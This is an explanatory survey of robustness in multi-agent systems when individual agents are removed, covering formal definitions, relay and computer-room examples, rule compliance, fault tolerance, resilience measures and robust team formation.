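# Robustness of multi-agent systems to the removal of individual agents

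## What it means that no agent is needed for the others' success

A multi-agent system is a set of agents that act in a shared environment, such as robots patrolling a site or programs booking a trip together. The system is robust to the removal of individual agents if any one agent can be removed and the others still succeed. Engineers value this robustness because machines break down and software goes offline. It also matters to people who study cooperation, because an agent that can succeed without any one of its partners may have less reason to help them.

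*An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tian, Luo and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent by its internal state, its possible inputs and outputs, and a rule (possibly a random one) that turns its current state and input into a new state and an output. The inputs include other agents' outputs from the previous step, which is how one agent comes to rely on another. In the paper's example of a flight-booking system, the payment agent has nothing to charge for until the search agent has found a flight, so a booking fails without the search agent. Another agent offers promotions after the booking, and the traveller gets the ticket with or without that agent.

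A goal is a condition that an agent or a group tries to bring about. *Development of Fault Tolerant MAS with Cooperative Error Recovery by Refinement* (Pereverzeva, Troubitsyna and Laibinis, 2012) defines a goal as a function that is true in some states of the world and false in the rest. For the paper's team of cleaning robots, the function is true once the whole territory is clean. When success comes in degrees, researchers use numerical rewards instead. A policy is the rule by which an agent picks its actions from what it observes. In the setting that *PLATO* (Saleh Abadi, Soh and colleagues, 2026) studies, each agent learns the policy that maximises the expected sum of its own rewards, with later rewards counting for less.

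A group in which no agent needs another is an awkward case for cooperative AI, because its members may have little to gain from one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) named this field and defined it as AI research that helps people and machines find ways to raise their joint welfare. The paper lists four capabilities that cooperation draws on: understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments and building institutions. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds the field, uses the term "cooperative intelligence" but admits that the skills it covers still need a proper definition. The foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), sorts failures by what the agents want. Agents with the same goal can miscoordinate, agents with different goals can come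 into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude.

### The definition in symbols

Let N be the group, and write N − i for the group without agent i. Removal means that i takes no actions, sends no messages and holds no resources. Let v(j, N) stand for how well agent j does when everyone in N is present. The system is robust to removal, with respect to the others' success, if for every agent i in N and every other agent j

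v(j, N − i) ≥ v(j, N).

This no-loss version is demanding because a group of ten must satisfy ninety such inequalities, and the property fails if even one agent loses a little when one particular colleague leaves. Agent i's own loss from being removed does not count, since the comparison covers only the others. The inequality also allows the others to gain. Two animals at one small water hole satisfy it, because each drinks more once the other has left. So the condition holds for agents that get in each other's way as well as for agents that do not affect each other.

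A weaker version requires only that j still succeed. If s(j) is the level at which j's goal counts as reached, this means v(j, N − i) ≥ s(j) for every i and every other j. If j needs 5 and earns 10 with i present but 8 without i, this version holds but the no-loss version fails. The no-loss version implies continued success only for agents that were already succeeding, since an agent that was failing can keep failing without any loss.

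The third version concerns the group's success. Let G(N) be true when the group N reaches its common goal, whoever benefits. The group version requires that G(N − i) be true for every agent i. The group's success and the others' success can each occur without the other. Cleaning robots may finish the territory after one of them fails, while another drains its battery on the extra work and misses a goal of its own. Or the remaining agents may each get what they want while the common goal fails, because it included a job that only the missing agent could do.

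### When the agent goes, what the others may do, and how many may go

The symbols leave three things open, and any working definition has to settle them.

An agent can be absent from the start or disappear midway. *PLATO* includes the second case: firefighting agents choose which fires to attack on a grid, and an agent that runs out of suppressant leaves. Saleh Abadi and colleagues represent this as the set of agents losing one member between consecutive time steps, while the others' reward functions stay the same. This makes a before-and-after comparison meaningful, since the remaining agents must have the same goals before and after the departure. *Agent-Oriented Planning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) describes a planning method in which a coordinating "meta-agent" handles the two cases differently. Between tasks, the coordinator signals the agents and plans with those that respond. If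 an agent fails to reply during a task, the coordinator must give the sub-task to an agent with similar abilities or divide the work differently.

Losing an agent midway is often harder on a group than never having it, because its half-finished work is lost too. But absence from the start can be worse. If an agent's only job is to unlock a gate, the others can't get through without it, but they no longer need it once the gate is open. A group can therefore withstand an agent's loss at one point and still fail if the agent is absent from the start, or the reverse, so a claim of robustness to midway removal needs to cover every moment at which the agent might be lost.

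The next choice is whether the others may re-plan. If they may not, they keep their existing policies, which must still work in the smaller group. If they may, they need only some good plan that doesn't involve the missing agent. *Distributed Heuristic Forward Search for Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) gives an example of re-planning. Several agents search together for a plan, and each keeps a list of partial plans to extend, labelled with the agents that take part in them. When an agent fails, the others remove every partial plan involving it from their lists and ignore any that arrive later. The search then finds a solution without the failed agent if one exists. Under this procedure, the group is robust to removal exactly when, for each member, some plan leaves that member out.

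When agents share a goal, letting them re-plan after a removal can only help, provided they plan well, since they could always keep their old policies. When they have separate goals, one agent's new plan can hurt another. Suppose agent i used to supply agent k with water. With i gone, k drains the well that agent j depends on, leaving j worse off than if k had kept its old policy. Re-planning also requires detecting the absence. Pereverzeva and colleagues prove that their cleaning robots reach the goal despite failures, with base stations that reassign the tasks of failed robots and take over the zones of failed stations. The proof assumes that a station can detect every failed robot attached to it and that messages always arrive.

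The line between a fixed policy and re-planning is less sharp than it looks, because a policy is a rule for reacting to what happens. In *Resilience of a synchronized multi-agent system* (Bereg, Caraballo and colleagues, 2016), for example, each patrol robot flies around its own circle and meets its neighbours at points where two circles come close. A robot that finds nobody at a meeting point crosses over and takes up the neighbour's route. This response is built into the robots' policy, so the work is redistributed without anyone making a new plan.

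The remaining choice is how many agents may be removed, which the same robots illustrate. Bereg and colleagues give each team two scores. The first is the largest number of robots that can leave while the survivors still cover every route. The second is the largest number that can leave before the survivors reach starvation, in which no robot ever again meets another at a meeting point. The two scores must differ if the circles form a tree, meaning a connected network without loops. A lone survivor's path then runs over every circle, so all but one of n robots can leave and the routes stay covered. That survivor has no other robot to meet, so the contact score is at most n − 2. Coverage is a still-succeeds standard, so it doesn't measure how often each point is visited. The lone robot passes each point once every n rounds, whereas the full team passed it every round. If the standard counted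 the frequency of visits, the team would have done worse from the first departures on.

### Three agents that pass on each other's messages

Suppose three agents, A, B and C, each have one message for a base, and the base accepts a message only if some agent other than its author has passed it on. An agent scores 1 if its message arrives and 0 if it does not.

With all three agents present, each can score 1. If C is removed, A and B can carry each other's messages, so both still score 1. The agents are interchangeable, so the same holds when A or B is removed. All six inequalities are therefore 1 ≥ 1, and the system is robust to removal in the no-loss sense. But if any two agents are removed, the remaining one has nobody to carry its message and scores 0.

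So A does not need B, and A does not need C, but A needs at least one of them. In this example, "there is no one A needs" is true and "A needs no one" is false, though the two are easily confused in everyday talk.

Even when no agent is needed for the others' success, robustness can depend on what the remaining agents may do after a loss. Suppose fixed policies make A always send through B, B through C, and C through A. Removing C then keeps B's message from being delivered, even though A could relay it. The task allows a robust solution, but these policies don't provide one. If B may re-plan, it can send through A instead, as long as it detects in time that C never confirmed receipt. Alternatively, every agent could send through both of the others from the start. No agent would then need to detect a loss, but the system would use six relays instead of three.

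The no-loss result holds even if relaying takes effort, provided the agents share the work evenly. Three agents carry three messages, one each, and after one leaves, the remaining two carry two, still one each. In total, three agents deliver three messages, two deliver two, and one delivers none. An agent's marginal contribution, the group's total with it minus the total without it, is therefore 1 in the full group. This is the agent's own message, since the others still deliver theirs without it. In a group of two, the marginal contribution is 2, because when one agent leaves, the other can no longer deliver its message either.

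### Why the definition does not detect cooperation

If each agent in the example had a private line to the base, the three would never interact. The other two would still score 1 after any one was removed, so all six inequalities would still hold. Removing one agent at a time therefore cannot distinguish agents that carry each other's messages from agents that never interact. Removing two can, because an agent left alone still reaches the base if it has a private line, but not if it needs a relay. Two removals are enough only because the group is so small. With twenty agents under the relay rule, the difference would appear only after nineteen had been removed.

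Success also does not show that the agents cooperated. *COOP²* (Yang, Nourzad and colleagues, 2026) criticizes current tests for groups of language-model agents because they mostly score the final outcome, and a system can succeed through individual effort alone or fail despite considerable cooperation. It defines cooperation as a process in which agents communicate, plan, revise and act to satisfy a task's requirements together. The requirements must be checkable, so that an observer can see whether the agents met them jointly. For example, two agents may have to lift an object at the same moment, stand in particular places, or have certain abilities or tools between them. By this standard, the relay agents cooperate and the agents with private lines do not, although the removal test cannot distinguish them.

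Luo, Liao and Meyer (2021) distinguish two kinds of independence in *A Formal Framework for Reasoning about Agents' Independence in Self-organizing Multi-agent Systems*. A set of agents is structurally independent if it takes no input from agents outside it. It is independent in its effects, which they call the semantic perspective, if it brings about a result by following its own rules no matter what the others do. In their example, two trains approach a one-track tunnel from opposite ends and tell each other how urgent their journeys are. The more urgent one goes first, and the other waits. The two trains together can guarantee a safe passage, but neither can do so alone because the other might ignore its rule and drive in.

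The removal test takes one of those trains off the line. The tunnel is then clear, and the other train passes through, provided its rule lets it proceed when there is no other train to consult. So neither train needs the other to be present, but each needs the other to follow the rule when it is. The case of the shared computer room depends on this difference. Guaranteed success whatever the others do is a stronger property. If doing nothing is among the things the others might do, guaranteed success implies that their absence is harmless, but the trains show that harmless absence does not imply guaranteed success.

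*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (Perrault and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes two sources of cooperative behaviour. An agent may value another's success for its own sake, or it may help because helping serves its own ends, for instance because it expects a favour in return. Robustness to removal weakens the second motive by an amount that depends on the system. In the relay group, if A offends B, C will still carry A's messages. But A would have no relay if it offended both, so it still benefits from a reputation for carrying messages. Agents with private lines have no such reason to help, and only concern for the others could move them to do so.

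It is hard to tell these motives apart by observing behaviour, so Perrault and Wilder propose varying the conditions until the two predict different actions. If a copy's reward runs against the agent's own, an agent that helps out of concern for the group should keep helping, while one that helps because copies usually share its goals should stop. They ran tests of this kind on current frontier models in a simulated economy, where each model instance completes tasks to pay for its upkeep and shuts down if its balance falls below zero. They found that different models cooperated through substantively different mechanisms. They also warn that changing how the task is framed can alter a model's behaviour dramatically, so the finding is better evidence that motives vary than a guide to what any one model will do elsewhere.

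### Redundancy, fault tolerance and resilience

Three neighbouring ideas are easy to mistake for robustness to removal, and each comes apart from it in a simple case.

Redundancy means having more agents or more capability than the task needs, but a redundant group can still depend on one agent. For example, three translators might be assigned to a job that needs only one. The first knows the language well, but the other two learned it from the same faulty dictionary. The group translates correctly while the first is there. If the first is removed, the other two agree on the wrong word.

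The benefit of voting among spare agents depends heavily on their errors being independent. If k agents vote on a yes-or-no question and err independently, with an average error rate e below one half, the chance that the majority is wrong is at most exp(−2k(½ − e)²). At an error rate of 30 per cent, this bound is about 0.30 for 15 agents and about 0.0003 for 100. When errors are strongly correlated the gain disappears, as Tian and colleagues found in an experiment with up to 15 classifiers, each trained on 100 examples. Accuracy fell as the classifiers shared more of their training data, and with complete overlap a vote of many did no better than a single classifier. Removing one of fifteen identical classifiers would leave the verdict unchanged, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment is therefore evidence about protection against error, which copies of one model may lack even where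 losing a copy does no harm. *Beyond Robustness*, a 2021 survey, warns similarly that redundancy and over-provisioning can leave a team of robots fragile to disruptions its designers had not modelled.

The three agents with private lines are the reverse case. The group has no spare capacity, because none of them can deliver another's message, but each can still deliver its own if the others are removed. They fail the group version if the common goal is that all three messages arrive.

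In computer systems engineering, fault tolerance means avoiding service failures in the presence of faults (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, 2004). A specification has to state which classes of fault it covers, and absence is one of many. Schneider, in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990), calls a system t fault tolerant if it meets its specification as long as no more than t of its components become faulty, and works out how many identical copies a service needs to achieve this. If a faulty copy simply stops, in a way the others can detect, t + 1 copies are enough, because at least one good copy always remains and any answer is correct. If a faulty copy may give arbitrary or malicious answers, the service needs 2t + 1 copies, so that the correct answers stay in the majority.

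With t = 1, tolerating the loss of a copy takes two copies, and tolerating a false answer takes three. A pair of copies survives the loss of either one, but if one stays and returns a false answer, the user has two conflicting answers and no way to choose between them. The relay group has the same weakness. If A sends its message through both B and C, and C alters it, the base receives two versions and cannot tell which is A's, even though the group would have succeeded without C.

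Losing a connection also differs from removing an agent, because the disconnected agent keeps acting where another can't observe it. Brown, Borowski and Marden (2017), in *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?*, proved for a class of game-theoretic control systems that when one agent loses contact with one other, the result can be arbitrarily bad. This holds no matter how weakly the two affect each other or how the cut-off agent tries to compensate for the missing information. How much harm is possible depends on the structure of the problem, and in a few restricted settings there is none. So even if an agent can be removed without harm, losing a connection to it may still do harm.

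Another difference is that Schneider's copies have no goals of their own; the service exists for its user. Fault tolerance therefore resembles the group version, but it has no counterpart to the question of whether each remaining agent reaches its own goal.

Resilience is the broadest of the three terms. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*, define cooperative resilience as the ability of a collective of people, machines or both to anticipate, prepare for, resist, recover from and transform under disruptive events that threaten its joint welfare. Robustness to removal covers at most the ability to resist, and only for one kind of event. *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025) similarly describes robustness as resistance to change without reorganisation, which is narrower than the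 definitions above that let the remaining agents re-plan. Schweitzer (2026), in *Resilience*, treats resilience as a compromise between robustness and the capacity to adapt, so that more of one may mean less of the other.

Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues also use a different measurement. They record an indicator of welfare over time, once with the disruption and once without it, and divide the area under the disrupted curve by the area under the undisturbed one, separately for the decline and the recovery. They then average the two ratios, weighted by the length of each phase, counting the time before the disruption as a ratio of 1. Suppose the disruption starts at time 10, welfare reaches its lowest point at 20, and the recovery phase ends at 40. If the group keeps half its normal welfare during the decline and 80 per cent during the recovery, it scores (10 + 0.5 × 10 + 0.8 × 20) / 40, or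 about 0.78. A group can thus lose a member, do badly for a while and still score fairly well, whereas the no-loss version would record a failure.

*Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) gives a shorter definition, which requires the group to sustain its performance through the coordinated behaviour of its members. This excludes the agents with private lines, who do not coordinate. In the experiments by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, agents harvest apples from trees that regrow only while enough fruit is left. The disruptions were changes to the environment or the arrival of newcomers that harvest unsustainably. A group of harvesters could pass every removal test, because each would do better if any other left, and still lose all the trees to one newcomer that overharvests.

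## Four users of a shared computer room

An agent that stays and breaks the rules can do harm that its absence would not. Research on normative systems makes this difference precise. A normative system, or social law, is a set of rules that restricts what agents may do. Shoham and Tennenholtz introduced social laws in the 1990s and assumed that every agent would obey them unconditionally. *A Truthful Multiunit Profit-Optimal Mechanism for Synthesizing Social Laws* (2026) still describes relaxing that assumption as an urgent problem.

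Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008), in *Robust Normative Systems*, asked which agents, and how many, must comply for the rules to achieve their purpose. They expected some non-compliance in any large system. A message about the rules may never arrive, an agent may decide that the rules do not serve its interests, or a computer virus may ignore them. Designers can try to make compliance benefit agents, or punish violations, but neither remedy is always available. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, propose treating violators differently according to the type of disobedience, so that some violations are treated as a sign that the rules need reform. The 2008 analysis makes no such distinction and lets a non-compliant agent do anything the system makes possible.

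### The rules and the objective

Ågotnes and colleagues represent a system as a graph. Each node is a state of the whole system, and each arrow is a move by one agent. A path along the arrows is one way events could unfold. A normative system is a set of forbidden arrows, and it must leave at least one permitted arrow out of every state so that the system never gets stuck.

When an agent complies with the rules, its forbidden arrows disappear from the graph. The rules are effective if the designer's objective holds in the graph that remains. The objective is a formula in computation tree logic, a language for statements about branching futures, such as "on every path, the job eventually gets done" or "on some path, the alarm never rings".

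The paper's main example is a computer room at a conference, with one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. They take turns in a fixed order and start with nothing. The model forces every agent to pick up one item at a time, to take only items it needs, to take no more than one of each type, and to take something useful whenever it can.

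Under the rule that agents can break, an agent that holds everything it needs when its turn comes must release it all. The objective is that at every point on every path, each agent will later hold everything it needs at once. Every agent therefore gets to work again and again, though the objective sets no limit on the wait.

### Whose compliance is necessary

A coalition is any set of agents. It is sufficient if the rules are effective whenever all its members comply, regardless of which other agents comply. It is necessary if the rules are never effective unless all its members comply. In this setting, an agent is necessary if the rules are never effective unless it complies. This definition leaves open whether the agent has to be present.

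Both a and b are necessary in the computer room because there is only one printer. If either breaks the rule, it can keep the printer forever, and the other never gets to work.

But a and b are not sufficient by themselves. Suppose a takes a PC, b takes the printer, and c and d take one scanner each. If c and d never return the scanners, b never gets one. It is enough for either c or d to comply as well, because the other can then keep at most one scanner, and those who need the second scanner can share it. There are always enough PCs, since only a and c use them. So the sufficient coalitions are {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and all four agents together.

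Ågotnes and colleagues also consider how many agents comply, regardless of which ones. The rules are k-sufficient if they are effective whenever at least k agents comply, and k-necessary if they are never effective when fewer than k comply. The resilience of the rules is the largest number of agents that can stop complying without defeating the objective, no matter which agents they are. With n agents, resilience is n minus the smallest k for which the rules are k-sufficient.

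In the computer room, the coalitions {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} are sufficient, but {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} are not. The rules are therefore 4-sufficient but not 3-sufficient, so their resilience is 4 − 4 = 0. They are 3-necessary because no pair is sufficient. The resilience is 0 even though c or d can defect alone without harm, because it is measured for the worst choice of defector, which here is a or b.

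The two numbers can also be equal, as when all four agents need only a PC. If two of them keep a PC each, the third PC still circulates between the other two. If three keep one each, the fourth agent gets nothing. The rules are therefore both 2-sufficient and 2-necessary, and their resilience is 2. A fifth user would leave the resilience at 2, because it would still take three defectors to hold all three PCs.

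The paper calls rules "k-robust" when they are both k-sufficient and k-necessary, so its k is the number of agents that must comply. For a group of a given size, a larger k means more fragile rules. This is nearly the reverse of a k-robust team, which can still do its task after losing any k members. *Robustness against Agent Failure in Hedonic Games* (2019) uses k in the team sense. It studies how agents sort themselves into groups according to whom they like, and calls an outcome robust if it stays stable after any k or fewer players are removed. In *Beyond Ability* (2026), a system is k-robust if no coalition of up to k agents can force a given outcome or prevent it.

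### What changes when one user leaves

Ågotnes and colleagues next suppose that a has left the room, and the objective covers only b, c and d. Nobody now competes with b for the printer, and the only shortage is of scanners, with two for three users. If any two agents comply, the third can keep only one scanner, so the other continues to circulate. If only one complies, the other two can keep both scanners. Any two agents are therefore sufficient, and the resilience is 3 − 2 = 1.

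So a had to comply while it was present, but removing it does no harm. The remaining agents can still all succeed, and they can now tolerate one defector instead of none. Agent b needed a to give the printer back, and an agent that has left the room is not holding the printer.

The same reasoning covers the other departures, which the paper does not work through.

| Who has left | What is still scarce | Compliance needed among those who remain | Resilience |
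|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Printer and scanners | a, b, and either c or d | 0 |
| a | Scanners | Any two | 1 |
| b | Nothing | None | 2 |
| c | Printer | a and b | 0 |
| d | Printer | a and b | 0 |

Without b, there is enough of everything for the three remaining users to keep what they need permanently, so they don't need the rule. (The resilience is 2 rather than 3 only because the definition caps it at one less than the number of agents.) Without c or d, there are enough scanners, but a and b still have to share the printer.

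In every row, all the remaining agents reach their goals if they all comply. The room is therefore robust to removal in this weaker sense, but the resilience of its rules is zero. A designer who tested the system only by removing agents would find no weak point, but would conclude that a and b were indispensable if the only test were to let agents disobey.

The others cannot always do without an agent whose compliance is necessary. Suppose the printer runs out of paper, and the rules require agent a to refill it. Agent b cannot print if a neglects the job or has left. An agent's absence is harmless when the others need it only to refrain from something, such as keeping the printer. Its absence does as much harm as neglect when they need it to do something that nobody else can do.

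It also matters whether defection is permanent. If a keeps the printer for one extra round and then returns it, b waits longer but still gets to work, so the objective still holds, as it does after any finite number of such lapses. *Specifying Robustness* (2013) belongs to a line of work that measures robustness by the number of faults instead of the number of disobedient agents. By that measure the computer room is very tolerant, although a single agent that never returns the printer defeats the objective.

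### When no agent is necessary

Two tests show that nobody's compliance is necessary. The first is to find two sufficient coalitions with no member in common. A necessary agent must belong to every coalition whose compliance makes the rules effective, so if two such coalitions share no member, no agent is necessary.

The second test is whether the rules are k-sufficient for some k smaller than n. If they are, no agent is necessary, because the other n − 1 agents number at least k, and the rules are effective when those agents comply, even if the remaining one does not. When the four users need only PCs, for example, the rules are 2-sufficient, so none of the four is necessary.

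More compliance is worse for some objectives, and these arguments do not assume that it is always better. Suppose a building has two fire doors, each with its own guard, and a rule forbids the guards to unlock them. Part of the objective is that people can still get out. If only one guard complies, people can leave through the other door, but if both comply, there is no way out. Each complying agent removes arrows from the graph, so an objective that requires some path to exist can fail when enough arrows are gone.

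This is why the definition of a sufficient coalition also covers every larger coalition. The paper's example uses the odd objective that b might never get its resources. The objective holds if b alone complies, because a can keep the printer, but it fails if a, b and c all comply, so {b} is not a sufficient coalition.

Too much participation can also directly cause a task to fail. In an example from *Big, but not unruly* (2014), a task succeeds only if between 80 and 90 per cent of the agents contribute. With 100 agents, the task fails if a 91st contributes, so a rule that everyone must contribute would make it fail if all the agents obeyed it.

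A universal objective must hold on every path, so extra compliance, which only removes paths, cannot break it. Luo and colleagues prove a similar result for agents that follow local rules. If a coalition guarantees an outcome whatever the others do, every larger coalition containing it does too.

The computer room's objective is universal. For universal objectives, an agent is necessary exactly when it belongs to every sufficient coalition. The coalitions {a, b, c} and {a, b, d} share a and b, so these are the necessary agents. This equivalence may not hold for other objectives, because a coalition may make the rules effective without being sufficient, as {b} did above.

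### What it costs to check

Testing whether a given coalition is sufficient is co-NP-complete in general. In a co-NP problem, every "no" answer has a short proof that is easy to check, but a "yes" answer may not. Here, the proof of a "no" is a larger coalition whose compliance fails to achieve the objective. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. Unless P = NP, no method can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the input.

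To prove this, Ågotnes and colleagues translate logical formulas into normative systems. Each variable in the formula becomes an agent with a forbidden detour through a state where that variable is true. The variable counts as true if the agent defects, which makes the state reachable, and false if the agent complies. Each pattern of defection corresponds to one row of the formula's truth table, so the rules are effective under every pattern exactly when the formula is true in every row. The table for a formula with 20 variables has more than a million rows, and every known method takes exponential time on some of these formulas.

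Testing whether a coalition is necessary is also co-NP-complete, as are the tests for k-sufficiency, k-necessity and the paper's k-robustness. Suppose a designer trusts certain agents to comply and wants to know whether any set of rules would make their compliance sufficient. This problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which most computer scientists believe makes it harder than the co-NP-complete tests. The designer has to search through possible sets of rules and, for each one, consider every coalition that includes the trusted agents. Ågotnes and colleagues point out that rules for everyone may give better results than rules for only the trusted agents if others comply as well.

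For universal objectives, the designer can test sufficiency in polynomial time. Extra compliance can do no harm, so it is enough to delete the given coalition's forbidden arrows, leave everyone else's in place and check the objective once. The designer can therefore find every necessary agent with n checks, one for each agent, by testing whether the objective fails when everyone else complies. If it never fails, the resilience is at least 1.

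Finding the exact resilience can take much longer, because the number of possible groups of defectors grows quickly. With 30 agents, there are about 155 million ways to choose 15 of them. "Polynomial" also refers to the size of the graph, which can be very large. Twenty agents that are each either working or waiting give more than a million states. Designers can therefore save a lot of computation by stating the objective in universal form where possible and by checking single defectors first.

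### Sensors, relief valves and conditions that a number cannot state

Some conditions depend on the roles of the agents that comply. Ågotnes and colleagues give the example of a system that will not overheat as long as at least one sensor works and either a relief valve or the automatic shutdown works. To state such conditions, they use coalition predicates, which are formulas that are true of some coalitions and false of others. A basic predicate is true of a coalition if the coalition contains certain agents, lies within a certain set of agents, or has at least a certain number of members. Predicates can be combined using "not" and "or", which are enough to define "and".

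If S is the set of sensors, R the set of relief valves and h the shutdown, the condition is

(some member of S) and (some member of R, or h).

Suppose the six devices are three sensors, two valves and a shutdown. One working sensor and one working valve are enough to keep the system safe, but three working sensors are not enough if both valves and the shutdown have failed. So no threshold on the number of working devices separates the safe cases from the unsafe ones. The resilience is 2, because the system stays safe when any two devices fail but not when all three sensors do. This number doesn't show that 49 of the 64 possible combinations of working devices are safe, including some with four failures.

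The computer room also needs a predicate, namely a and b and (c or d). Once a has left, the condition becomes "at least two", which a number can express. When b has left, nobody needs to follow the rules, so the predicate is true of every coalition. Any robustness condition can be written as a predicate, if necessary by listing every coalition that works, but the list may grow exponentially with the number of agents. Checking that a predicate describes a system correctly is also co-NP-complete.

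### Agents that choose strategies, join and leave

*Robust normative systems and a logic of norm compliance*, the journal version of Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge's paper, adds a logic for stating properties of compliance directly. The graph model gives each move to a single agent, but many systems depend on what several agents do at once, and on whether one agent can guarantee a result whatever the others do. *Reasoning under Compliance Assumptions in Normative Multiagent Systems* (Knobbout and Dastani, 2012) extends the approach to alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which describes what coalitions have strategies to bring about.

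The example is again the one-track tunnel with two trains, but this time both drivers choose simultaneously whether to wait or go. As before, neither can guarantee a safe passage alone. A rule now forbids driver 2 to wait before the first train has gone through. If driver 2 always obeys, driver 1 can let the other train pass and then follow. If driver 2 always disobeys, it waits, and driver 1 can go at once. Driver 1 therefore has a winning strategy in both cases, provided it knows whether driver 2 will always obey or always disobey.

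Knobbout and Dastani also show that an agent may not control whether it complies. In one small system, agent 2 can choose an action that puts agent 1 in violation whatever agent 1 does. If the objective required agent 1 to comply, achieving it would also depend on agent 2. Despite the richer language, the checks take time polynomial in the number of transitions, the size of the rule set and the length of the formula.

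The number of agents stays fixed during a run in all of these models. *Logic-based Specification and Verification of Homogeneous Dynamic Multi-agent Systems* (De Masellis and Goranko, 2019) presents a model in which agents can join or leave at every step. The agents are interchangeable, so what happens next depends only on how many of them take each action. The designer controls only some of them. A typical claim is that C defenders have a strategy to hold a fortress against N invaders.

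De Masellis and Goranko prove that if C defenders can guarantee a goal against N invaders, they can still guarantee it when C grows or N shrinks. Extra defenders can stand idle, and a larger group of invaders can do anything a smaller group can by leaving its extra members idle. If one defender defects to the invaders, C − 1 defenders face N + 1 invaders, whereas if that defender leaves, C − 1 face N. The remaining defenders can therefore guarantee after a departure any goal they could guarantee after a defection, so defection is at least as harmful as absence. The result requires that idle agents have no effect on events, which would not be true of a user who sat idle in the computer room while holding the printer.

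When membership changes, the best rules may change too. For instance, once b has left the computer room, making the others return everything they hold achieves nothing. *Normative Multiagent Systems* (2016) gives an example in which no fixed set of rules can satisfy all the consumers in a system, but rules that change with circumstances can. *Changing the Rules of the Game* (Galimullin, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2025) provides a logic for testing rule changes, such as new penalties or altered effects of actions, before anyone makes them. Checking one proposed change, which takes polynomial time, is easier than deciding whether any change up to a given size would achieve the objective, which is NP-complete.

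## Choosing a team that keeps every skill when members drop out

The users of the computer room were fixed, so the designer could only choose their rules. A designer who also picks the members can prepare for departures by hiring agents whose skills overlap. Okimoto, Schwind and colleagues (2015) studied this choice in *How to Form a Task-Oriented Robust Team*. In their model, each agent has a set of skills and a price, and a team costs the sum of its members' prices. A team can do its job if its members together have every skill the job requires. It is k-robust if that stays true after any k members leave. The members have no goals of their own, so the model concerns only the group's success.

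### The k + 1 rule

A team is k-robust exactly when at least k + 1 of its members hold each required skill. If only k members hold some skill, the team loses that skill when those k leave. If at least k + 1 members hold it, at least one of them remains after any k departures. So if r members hold the rarest required skill, the team can lose any r − 1 members and still have every required skill.

This rule makes a team easy to check, because the designer only has to count the agents that have each skill instead of testing every group of agents that could drop out.

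Suppose a job needs skills 1, 2 and 3. Agent a has skills 1 and 2, b has 2 and 3, and c has 1 and 3. Any two of them can do the job, but each pair has a skill that only one member holds. With all three agents, every skill has two holders, so the team is 1-robust.

The designer could instead start with a and b and add a copy of each. That takes four agents and gives skill 2 four holders, though it needs only two. The minimum is three agents, because each of the three skills needs two holders and each agent has two skills. In general, if a job needs m skills and no agent has more than s of them, a k-robust team has at least m(k + 1)/s members. To survive two departures, this job needs five agents (two like a, two like b and one like c), whereas three copies of a two-agent team would take six.

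Depending on prices, a team with overlapping skills can cost more than a team of duplicates. If agents a and b cost 1 each and agent c costs 3, a team of all three costs 5, while a team with two copies each of a and b costs 4.

If the designer can buy copies of agents, a k-robust team never has to cost more than k + 1 times the cheapest ordinary team, because buying that team k + 1 times is enough. Without copies, it can cost more. Okimoto and colleagues give an example with six different agents and a job that needs five skills. The cheapest ordinary team has three members and costs 7, while the cheapest 1-robust team has four members and costs 17. Most of the difference comes from one agent priced at 9, which is needed because two of the skills have only one other holder. No team drawn from these six is 2-robust, because only two agents have each of those skills.

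### Finding the cheapest team

Deciding whether any team within a given budget can do the job is NP-complete, even without robustness. NP is the counterpart of co-NP in which "yes" answers are easy to check, here by looking at the proposed team. Requiring k-robustness leaves the problem NP-complete, because the k + 1 rule makes a proposed robust team just as easy to check. Okimoto and colleagues call robustness "for free" in this sense, but this applies only to the computation, since the cost of the team rises from 7 to 17.

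They also wrote a search algorithm that finds every team for which no alternative is cheaper without being less robust, or more robust without being more expensive. With 30 agents and three required skills, there were about 12 such teams on average, and the search took 266 seconds, compared with 3,175 seconds for plain enumeration. When the designer instead fixes a budget and a value of k, the problem is hardest at intermediate budgets, because a search can quickly rule out every team if the budget is very tight and quickly find a suitable one if it is generous.

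For larger pools, a designer can build the team greedily, adding at each step the agent that fills the most remaining gaps. According to *Tight Approximation Bounds for Maximum Multi-Coverage* (2019), the resulting team is at most 1 + ln n times the smallest possible size, where n is the number of skills, even when each skill needs several holders. For 20 skills, the factor is about 4. *Randomized Bicriteria Approximation Algorithm for Minimum Submodular Cost Partial Multi-Cover Problem* (2017) cites a theorem of Dinur and Steurer that no fast method can guarantee a much better factor unless P = NP.

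### Hiring before or after the loss

The number of agents the designer must hire depends on when the designer learns who will be unavailable. Suppose a, b and c cost 1 each and one of them will be unavailable. If the designer learns which one before hiring, two agents are enough, since any two can do the job. If the designer must hire first and cannot hire again, all three are needed. If the designer can hire again later, they can start with a and b and add c only if one of them leaves. The total cost is then 2 if both stay and 3 if one leaves, but in the second case one skill is missing until c arrives.

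The last arrangement is a recoverable team, which Demirović, Schwind and colleagues (2018), in *Recoverable Team Formation*, defined through its recovery cost:

rc(T, k) = max over L of min over R of h(R).

Here L is any group of up to k members that leaves team T, R is any group of outsiders that restores the missing skills, and h(R) is their emergency price. The designer chooses T, the worst possible L leaves, and the designer then picks the cheapest R. A k-robust team has a recovery cost of zero. Recovery here can bring in outsiders, whereas the re-planning discussed earlier relied only on the remaining agents.

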